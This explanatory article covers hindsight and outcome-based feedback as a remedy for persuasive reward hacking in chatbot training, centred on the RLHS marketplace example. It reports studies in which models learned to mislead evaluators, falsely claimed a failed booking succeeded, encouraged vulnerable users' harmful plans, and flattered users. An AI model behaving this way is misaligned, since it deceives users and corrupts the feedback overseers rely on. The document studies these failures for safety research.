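# Hindsight and Outcome-Based Feedback as a Check on Persuasive AI

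## Scoring advice before and after its consequences are known

Hindsight feedback is a rating of an AI system's behaviour that an evaluator gives after seeing its consequences. Outcome-based reward is a similar score that a developer computes from a measured consequence, such as whether a program ran correctly or whether a customer returned a product. By contrast, when chatbots are trained on human opinion, a person usually reads an answer and rates it immediately.

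An immediate rating works well enough when the reader can see everything that matters, as with the tone of a letter. Advice is harder to judge because whether a recommendation to buy a television or enrol in a course is good depends on what happens after the user follows it. The evaluator, meaning the person or model whose judgment becomes the system's reward, has to guess at those consequences, and the advice itself influences the guess. A system that learns from such ratings can therefore earn reward by giving better advice or by making its advice look better. One proposed remedy is to delay the score until the consequences are known.

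### How ratings train a language model

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Such a model is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large untuned model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, and the part that uses people's judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method in 2022.

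The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers then have it write two or more answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the best. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a statistical survey that comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

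From the comparisons developers fit a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced so that it outputs one number per answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, an evaluator is equally likely to choose either. If answer 1 leads by one point, the probability that the evaluator chooses it is about 73%, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible, without checking whether those choices were right.

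In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers drift from those of the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the chatbot may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

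According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams building production systems usually repeat these steps and keep updating their comparisons and reward models. Ratings are no longer the only source of reward, since developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. But Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a lasting competitive advantage, even though other models now supply many of the comparisons.

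Descriptions of this process seldom include much about when people give their ratings. Paid annotators see two answers side by side and mark which they prefer, often on a five-point or eight-point scale that developers then reduce to a win or loss. Consumer applications offer a thumbs-up button or occasionally ask the user to choose between two answers. All of these methods collect a judgment within moments of someone reading the answers.

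### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists standard examples, including an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code answers to pass software tests. These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward hacking typically develops. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Further optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and for these outputs superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone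 can dominate the score. The score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls.

This gap can have two causes. The reward model may predict the evaluators' choices badly, in which case more comparisons should help. Or it may predict them well, but the choices may be a poor guide to what served the user. More comparisons of the same kind won't fix the second problem because they repeat the same error. Persuasion causes the second problem, so the proposals to score advice later change the conditions under which evaluators judge it.

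### A buyer, an assistant and three televisions

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an artificial marketplace that has ten kinds of product. The title stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a method that shows evaluators simulated consequences before they rate. In each round, a buyer with one absolute requirement faces three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant can read the full specifications, so the buyer has to ask.

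In one of these rounds, the buyer needs a television with 8K resolution (four times as many pixels as the more common 4K) and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its specifications don't list the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings tells the buyer that B has 8K resolution and is the most affordable choice, and the buyer picks B.

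To measure how such a purchase turned out, Liang and colleagues use a simple rule for what they call true utility, that is, how well the result serves what the buyer wanted:

- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a set that fails the requirement scores −1;
- buying a set that meets it scores the lowest price among the suitable sets, divided by the price paid.

Suppose that B turns out to be a 4K set. Then C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and B scores −1. The rule is crude in two ways: it gives a useless $1,010 television the same score as a useless $1,860 one, and it applies no penalty when the buyer leaves without buying even though a suitable set was available. One advantage is that it ignores how the buyer feels about the conversation.

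The rule also gives a standard for advice under uncertainty, since the assistant does not know B's resolution either. Let p be the probability that B has 8K. Buying B scores 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so it averages 2p − 1. Buying C scores 1 if B lacks 8K, but only 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if B has it, because a cheaper suitable set was available. The two averages are equal when p is about 0.87. Below that, an assistant that serves the buyer should recommend C, and in any case it should tell the buyer that B's resolution is unknown.

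At the end of the conversation, a buyer given the false answer expects to own the cheapest suitable set, which would score 1 under the rule. A buyer given an accurate answer expects the same of C. Ratings based on these expectations would at best be equal, and a buyer who saw both conversations side by side would probably prefer the one that seemed to save $428. The problem is worse when none of the three sets has 8K, which also happens in the marketplace. The honest answer then leads to no purchase and a score of 0. A false answer leads to an expected score of 1, one point above the honest answer, but an actual score of −1, one point below it.

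### Where a rating can enter

Liang and colleagues distinguish an interaction phase, in which the user talks with the assistant, from an acting phase, in which the user acts and experiences the result. A finer division shows when each kind of feedback occurs.

| Moment | In the television example | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant speaks | It describes the sets and recommends one | None |
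| The user is convinced or not | The buyer now believes that B has 8K, or doubts it | None directly; the belief colours any later rating |
| A first rating | The buyer scores the conversation | Foresight feedback |
| The user acts | The buyer orders A, B, C or nothing | A record of the sale |
| Consequences follow | The set arrives and shows an 8K picture or does not | A measured outcome, such as a return |
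| A second rating | The buyer scores the same conversation again | Hindsight feedback |

Foresight feedback is a rating given before the consequences are known, so it rests on the evaluator's prediction of them, even if no one asks for one. According to Liang and colleagues, it reflects the utility a person expects given their beliefs at the end of the conversation, which are partly shaped by what the assistant said. Hindsight feedback replaces the prediction with an observation. As far as the researchers know, companies that train advisory chatbots on user feedback, such as Amazon with its shopping assistant Rufus, collect only foresight feedback.

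Foresight and hindsight ratings differ in what the rater knows, and timing matters only because that knowledge usually takes time to acquire. In the human study in *RLHS*, for example, participants questioned a chatbot about a set of products, decided whether to buy, and only then gave their first rating. This was still foresight feedback, because they had not yet learned whether the product met their requirement. The researchers then told them, asked for a second rating, and let them keep the product or return it. Participants who had bought nothing received no new information, so they based their second rating on the same information as their first.

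The sale happens before the television arrives, so it should not be treated as an outcome, even though it is a logged fact that involves no opinion. A measurement helps only if it is taken after the truth has become apparent. An assistant rewarded for sales would benefit from the false claim about B at least as directly as one rewarded for first ratings.

Even in hindsight, a buyer may not know about a better option. A buyer who pays $1,860 for A may be delighted to learn on delivery that it has 8K, but won't learn from owning A that C would have done the same job for $422 less. The second rating can therefore be high while true utility is 0.77. Even an honest, well-informed later rating is only a proxy for true utility, though a better one than the first rating.

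### Choices in designing later feedback

Advice can be scored by its real consequences or by simulated ones. Real consequences are accurate by definition, but Liang and colleagues point to the practical and ethical difficulty of exposing people to bad results to collect training data. The alternative is to have a model, the simulator, generate plausible consequences and show them to the evaluator. This takes seconds and harms nobody, but simulated consequences are only as informative as the simulator is accurate.

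A second decision is whether to have a person rate the consequences or to use a measurement instead. With software tests, for example, the code passes or fails regardless of how confidently it is explained. But measurements are narrow. Wang and colleagues note that automatic checks reward a correct final answer and ignore how the model reached it, which leaves room for guesses and invented reasoning. Similarly, returns are a clear signal about some television purchases, but they miss disappointed buyers who found returning the television too much trouble. A human rating can include more of what the buyer cared about, but it also reintroduces opinion.

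The hindsight horizon is how far into the future a designer follows an action's consequences before scoring it. Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which the horizon is zero. A day after delivery is long enough to settle the 8K question, but it takes years to learn whether the set lasts or whether an online course led to a better job. In the mathematical model that Liang and colleagues use, rewards count for less by a constant factor with each step into the future, so each step added to the horizon shrinks the largest possible error from ignoring later rewards by the same factor. Outside the model, a longer wait also delays the training data and gives unrelated events more time to affect the result.

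A developer can combine these decisions freely, for example by pairing simulated consequences with a human rating and no real delay, or real consequences with an automatic measurement a year later. Different combinations fail in different ways.

In every combination, the hope is that the false claim about B will no longer be rewarded once the score depends on what B turned out to be, which follows almost from the definition. But the assistant may still receive more reward when the buyer is contented than when the buyer is disappointed, and the buyer who gives the second rating has been through the same conversation. The assistant could raise that rating by telling the buyer that 4K is indistinguishable from 8K at normal viewing distance. It could also talk the buyer out of a return, so that the log shows none. The central question about hindsight and outcome-based feedback is therefore whether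 scoring later removes the reward for persuasion or shifts it to influencing whoever judges the outcome and what gets recorded.

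## How persuasion raises ratings given before the outcome

Foresight feedback depends on the evaluator's expectations, so an adviser can raise ratings by improving the likely outcome or by changing what the evaluator believes about it.

The television example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the buyer has learned that A and C are 4K sets in this round, so only B might have the required 8K. Under the scoring rule described earlier, leaving without a television scores 0 and buying B has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is now the buyer's estimate of the probability that B has 8K.

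The buyer starts with p = 0.3, so buying has an expected score of −0.4 and leaving is the better choice. The assistant then claims that B has 8K. The buyer mostly trusts the assistant, so p rises to 0.9 and the expected score rises to 0.8. The television hasn't changed, and if B is a 4K set, the purchase scores −1.

Without the claim, the buyer would have left with a score of 0, so the claim raises the score the buyer expects at the end of the conversation by 0.8 points and lowers the actual score by 1 point. The formula doesn't include B's true resolution, so training on such ratings rewards any wording that raises p, true or not. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. Liang and colleagues saw this in their marketplace, where training on early ratings lowered true utility.

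### When a higher rating reflects learning

The buyer's belief can also rise from 0.3 to 0.9 because they have learned something. Suppose the assistant finds a retailer's data sheet that lists B as 8K, and such sheets are right nine times in ten. Then 0.9 is a reasonable belief and 0.8 a reasonable expectation, and the buyer would give the same early rating as after the false claim. A higher rating after an explanation therefore does not prove manipulation, and a developer who discarded all such ratings would also lose the ones that rose because the explanation was good.

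Suppose many buyers ask about sets like B, and 30% of those sets have 8K. An honest assistant that can look up the resolution tells each buyer the truth, so 30% of them buy and score 1, while the rest leave and score 0. Their average expectation at the end of the conversation is 0.3, and so is their average result. A second assistant tells everyone that B has 8K. Its buyers all expect 0.8, but their average result is −0.4. The dishonest assistant's early ratings are 0.5 points higher than the honest one's, even though its results are 0.7 points worse.

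Telling the two apart requires comparing what buyers believed with the televisions they received. The most informative experiments on persuasion make this kind of comparison.

### Ratings checked against known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

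The researchers used ordinary RLHF to train two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

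35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
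|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last, while the models' correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain it either.

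After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye. Some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

Learning cannot explain the higher approval, because the evaluators' judgments became less accurate. The evaluators' error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when judgments of similar arguments were used as the reward. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Evaluators with unlimited time might have caught more errors, but people who rate chatbots seldom take even three minutes.

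These answers were already right or wrong when the evaluators judged them, so the evaluators lacked facts about the present. Advice about the future also depends on facts that no one can check in advance.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot users see even less of what the chatbot does than paid evaluators do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

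In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. During training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A real traveller might give a good rating and not discover until check-in that the booking had failed.

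In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from details in their backgrounds and encouraged their plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all conversations. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

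This result depends heavily on the simulation. Williams and colleagues picked settings in which they expected trouble, and they had a model write backgrounds for the vulnerable users that implied they were gullible or overdependent. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify in real conversations. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small exploitable group when the conversation reveals who belongs to it. It doesn't measure how large that group is among real users.

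A few months later, OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

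The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of immediate approval. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

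The episode does not show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that a response was good.

### What users approved of and later regretted

The largest body of evidence from ordinary use concerns Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, the chatbot agreed with users that relatives and colleagues were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete messages to a romantic partner, which the user apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about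 one in 1,300 (0.076%) of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

In a few conversations, the user's own words showed that the distortion had actually occurred. When users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's guidance, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. The 1.5 million conversations included about 50 cases of people who had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, and many wrote back that they immediately regretted it or that the message "wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief, the thumbs-up rate stayed above average. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators,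 yet most said they still held the belief and expressed no regret.

Bad consequences seem to lower a rating only if the user recognises them as bad. A later rating would probably have caught many of the regretted messages but missed many of the conspiracy theories, since users who still hold a false belief can give a high rating later too.

These data are limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sober answer, each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers could count regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distorting answers, then used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to be distorting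 as answers picked at random, so the reward model did little to discourage distorting answers, though it did not clearly favour them as raw user ratings seemed to.

### Experiments with flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who received affirmation rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated its answers 9% higher.

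No one can say who was right in those private conflicts, so two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, used written dilemmas in which an online community had already judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a single reply. The affirming reply raised their sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, moving their judgment away from the community's verdict.

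*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the time they spent with other people did not change. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

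Users may not realise that a chatbot is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked novices to fix faulty machine learning programs with a chatbot's help. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and performed poorly, and most participants did not notice the sycophancy.

More flattery does not always raise ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default version, which had no special instructions. The two versions instructed to flatter were rated no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral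 model would score 50%.

In a different test, a user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the most flattering one with 8.7%. The satisfaction ratings came from the policy discussions, so they are not evidence that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may simply have disliked a blunter tone. In a separate writing study with 198 people, the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

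### Professors rated before the next course

Universities have relied on early ratings for much longer than chatbot developers, and they can check those ratings against later results. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so popular professors cannot attract better students. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams. Professors divide the grading by question, so a lenient grader cannot raise the marks of just one class. Students must then take further mathematics and engineering courses that build on calculus.

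Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses, then compared both estimates with students' evaluations of the professors. The evaluations correlated at 0.36 with results in calculus and at −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth on evaluations and seventh on calculus results.

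Students of well-rated professors tended to do better on the common exam, and this positive correlation is evidence that the evaluations reflected some real learning. Carrell and West speculate that some professors may teach closely to that exam, which professors see in advance, while others spend more time on understanding that helps students later. The effects were modest, with a professor one standard deviation above average changing students' later results by about 5% of a standard deviation. The negative correlation comes from calculus alone. Across all subjects, an earlier draft by Carrell and West found only that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement.

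An administrator who waited for the calculus exam would have had a measured outcome rather than just opinion, and would still have found some support for the students' ratings. Evidence against the ratings appeared only in results from later courses.

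## Hindsight simulation: showing evaluators simulated outcomes

The Air Force Academy had to wait until students took later courses to find out which calculus professors had helped them. Hindsight simulation avoids this wait by having a model generate the consequences. Liang and colleagues released their method, RLHS, in January 2025, and the final paper appeared in Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2026.

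RLHS changes one step of ordinary RLHF. Before choosing between two answers, the evaluator learns the actual or simulated outcome of the advice.

### From a conversation to a training signal

In the marketplace, one comparison runs as follows:

1. A simulated buyer asks about three products. The assistant, whose prompt contains the specifications, answers.
2. The buyer chooses A, B or C, or leaves without buying.
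3. The simulator produces the consequence. For example, the television has the required 8K resolution or lacks it.
4. The buyer goes through the same steps at a second shop, whose assistant answers differently.
5. The evaluator reads both conversations, decisions and consequences, and picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
6. The developer adds this preference to the training data.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the consequences.

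In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B plays the buyer, the simulator and the evaluator. The assistants are two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Before each purchase, the buyer writes out its reasoning and then picks the option it gives the highest probability. Liang and colleagues use two shops because customers who rate a service tend to compare it with earlier ones.

For each assistant and each type of advice, the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. Generating a full set took more than two days, and training took one or two. Getting the training feedback from real buyers would have required 10,000 people to order televisions and wait for delivery, and many would have ended up with the wrong one.

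There are two ways to train the assistant on these preferences. With PPO, a reward model fitted to the comparisons scores the assistant's new answers. It receives the prompt and the answer but not the consequence, so it has to learn to predict what an evaluator with hindsight would prefer. It can probably learn this in the marketplace, because the prompt lists the specifications and a false claim about B doesn't match them. When the prompt lacks such facts, the reward model has less information on which to base its prediction.

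DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose the evaluator preferred an honest answer to a false one. DPO calculates

d = β × [log(π(honest) / π₀(honest)) − log(π(false) / π₀(false))]

where π is the probability that the assistant now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β sets how strongly changes in probability count. It then treats 1 / (1 + e^−d) as the chance that an evaluator prefers the honest answer, and adjusts the assistant to make the recorded choice more probable. At the start d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the honest answer and halving that of the false one raises the chance to 80%.

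Neither algorithm needs the simulator once training ends. The finished assistant answers a customer directly, like any other chatbot.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The case for RLHS rests on two ways of averaging over what might happen. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the buyer doesn't know, such as B's resolution. Let z be the buyer's state of mind at that moment, and let θ stand for the buyer's preferences. Counting time from the end of the conversation, the buyer's utility over a horizon of N steps is

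U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. EU(s, z; θ) is the average utility when the world starts in state s and a person in state of mind z acts in it. The state of the world determines what B really is, and the state of mind determines whether the buyer orders it.

Liang and colleagues then define two values, written here with slightly simpler symbols:

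- Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over s ~ b(s | z)
- Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over s ~ P(s | w)

The symbol ~ means that s is drawn from the probability distribution on its right. The foresight and hindsight values differ only in this distribution. The foresight value uses b, the person's beliefs about the world given their state of mind, while the hindsight value uses P, the simulator's estimate given its information w.

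The buyer's state of mind therefore affects the foresight value in two ways, through what the buyer does and through what the buyer expects to happen as a result. It affects the hindsight value only through what the buyer does.

The hindsight value is still a prediction, so its full name in the paper is the "AI-expected" hindsight value. Each comparison samples one possible state of the world and simulates what happens next, and thousands of comparisons together approximate the average over possible states. If the developer waited for real deliveries instead, s would be the actual state of the world.

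The mathematics also assumes, for simplicity, that the person and the simulator share the same rules for how the world works and disagree only about its state. This fits the television example, where both would agree on what an 8K set does and might disagree only about whether B is one. For an online course, the "state" also has to include whether employers value the certificate and whether this student will finish.

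### The television under both kinds of feedback

In the original round, A and C have 8K, and the specifications for the cheaper B don't list its resolution. At the first shop, the assistant claims that B has 8K, and the buyer orders B. At the second, the assistant explains that B's resolution is unlisted and recommends C, which the buyer orders.

An evaluator who reads both conversations must judge both purchases using the same estimate of p, the probability that B has 8K. Under the earlier scoring rule, buying B scores 2p − 1 on average, and buying C scores roughly 1 − 0.30p. Suppose the false claim leads the evaluator to estimate p at 0.9, while the simulator's estimate is 0.3.

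| Kind of feedback | Probability that B has 8K | Score for buying B | Score for buying C | Answer reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.9 (evaluator's belief) | 0.80 | 0.73 | The false claim |
| Hindsight | 0.3 (simulator's estimate) | −0.40 | 0.91 | The honest answer |

Individual comparisons don't always match these averages. In three out of ten simulations, B turns out to have 8K, and the evaluator sees a buyer who got what they needed and saved $428. The false claim wins those comparisons by luck. The honest answer wins the other seven, so a reward model fitted to many such comparisons scores it about 0.85 points higher on the Bradley-Terry scale.

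Now suppose B is more likely than not to have 8K, with the simulator putting the probability at 0.6. C is still much the better purchase on average, at 0.82 against 0.20 for B, because a useless television leaves the buyer far worse off than a slightly expensive one. But an evaluator who always picks whichever purchase turned out better would pick B six times in ten. Comparisons record which purchase was better but not by how much, so training would favour the false claim.

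An evaluator who chooses more reliably when the difference in utility is larger avoids most of this problem. If we apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the utility scores, the evaluator picks B only about 39% of the time, because B wins narrowly and loses by a lot. RLHS therefore depends on evaluators both seeing a bad outcome and conveying how bad it was.

### The independence condition

Liang and colleagues' method requires, roughly, that the conversation may affect what the user does but not the prediction of what follows from a given action. Advice would be useless if it couldn't change the purchase. But once the buyer has ordered B, nothing the assistant said should change the resolution the simulator gives B.

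When the simulator is a language model, developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The prompt includes the fact that the buyer ordered B but not the assistant's description of it. If the prompt included the whole conversation, the simulator might treat the claim about 8K as fact and describe a satisfied customer. The assistant's words would then influence the score as they do in foresight feedback, but by misleading the simulator instead of the buyer.

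The condition explains how an inaccurate simulator can still remove the reward for lying. Suppose only 30% of sets like B have 8K, but the simulator's estimate is 60%. It then scores purchases of B at 0.20 on average, when the correct figure is −0.40. The error is the same whether the assistant promised 8K or admitted that the resolution was unlisted, so the promise adds nothing to the score if the buyer would order B in either case. If the buyer is choosing between B and C, C still has the higher average score, as it does for any estimate below about 87%.

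The independence condition prevents the assistant from gaining by making a given purchase look better than it is, but the assistant can still gain by steering the buyer towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator's estimate is 95%, buying B averages 0.90 and buying C only 0.72. The assistant then earns more when the buyer orders B, and a false promise may be the easiest way to get that order.

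An accurate simulator doesn't ensure that only honest answers are rewarded either. Suppose the assistant tells the buyer that B is definitely a 4K set, when nobody knows whether it is. The buyer orders C, the outcome is good, and the simulated outcome is the same as after an honest answer. The feedback rewards statements that lead to good decisions. Most true statements about products do, but a false statement gets the same credit if it leads to the same decision.

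The simulator can even be the assistant's own model, which the researchers also tested. This may still work if the assistant has learned to mislead buyers, because a model can make false claims while retaining accurate information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that training for immediate satisfaction had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. Such a model might tell a customer that B has 8K and still give a sensible estimate when a developer separately asks it to simulate the delivery.

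The condition also doesn't cover the simulated buyer. That model has to read the conversation, so the assistant can learn to exploit patterns in how it responds. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) saw an agent exploit a fixed model in a similar role, which is one reason they prefer approval that doesn't depend on outcomes.

In the formulas, the score depends only on what happens to the buyer after the conversation. In practice, the evaluator reads both the conversation and its consequence, then judges which shop gave the more satisfactory service. A model or person making that judgment may also give credit for a friendly tone, or forgive a bad purchase because the assistant sounded careful.

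### Partial and oracle hindsight

With partial hindsight, the evaluator sees simulated consequences only for the option the user chose, such as whether the television the user bought has 8K. Oracle hindsight gives the evaluator full information, including the features of the televisions the user did not buy.

Partial hindsight is closer to ordinary life, since a buyer learns nothing about C from owning A. It works well against false claims about the chosen product, which the buyer soon discovers, but less well against omissions.

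Liang and colleagues describe one such failure. A buyer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Dishwasher A has adjustable racks and costs $950. B also has them and costs $770. C costs $584, but its specifications don't mention its racks. An assistant trained with partial hindsight says that only A meets the requirement. The buyer orders A, explaining that it has no information about the other two.

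When dishwasher A arrives, its racks do adjust, and nothing the buyer can observe about it contradicts the advice. Yet the purchase scores at most 770/950 (about 0.81), and only 0.61 if C's racks also adjust. An evaluator with oracle hindsight would have known that B met the requirement for $180 less. The researchers conclude that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to hide or misstate prices.

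Partial hindsight has a similar blind spot when the buyer leaves without buying. If the assistant wrongly says that none of the sets has 8K, the buyer goes home and learns nothing more. The evaluator can't tell this case from one where the shop had nothing suitable, unless the other shop in the comparison sold the buyer a suitable set.

Oracle hindsight is easy to provide in the marketplace because the researchers wrote the product tables themselves. Elsewhere it requires knowing what would have happened if the user had acted differently. A simulator can describe the career a student would have had after taking a different course, but nobody can check that description against the student's life. The word "oracle" refers to how much the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who sees more simulated consequences relies more on the simulator.

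### How far ahead the evaluator needs to see

Partial and oracle hindsight differ in how many options the evaluator sees. The hindsight horizon, N in the formula for utility, is how far ahead the evaluator sees. Liang and colleagues bound the error that a limited horizon can cause.

The rewards after step N contribute γᴺ⁺¹r_{N+1} + γᴺ⁺²r_{N+2} and so on. Each r lies between some lowest value r_min and some highest value r_max, and the powers of γ from N + 1 onwards add up to γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ). So whatever happens after the horizon, it can change the difference in utility between two interactions by at most

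γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The bound is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and about 0.13 at N = 40.

The paper's theorem extends this to preferences. It assumes the evaluator is "Boltzmann rational", meaning that the probability of preferring one interaction over another rises with its advantage in utility, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. As the horizon grows, the evaluator's preference probabilities approach those of someone who had seen everything that followed.

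How quickly they converge depends on how sensitive the evaluator is to differences in utility. If one point of utility equals one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, an error of 3.1 points can shift a preference probability by as much as 66 percentage points, which is enough to reverse most preferences. An error of 0.13 points can shift it by only about 3 percentage points.

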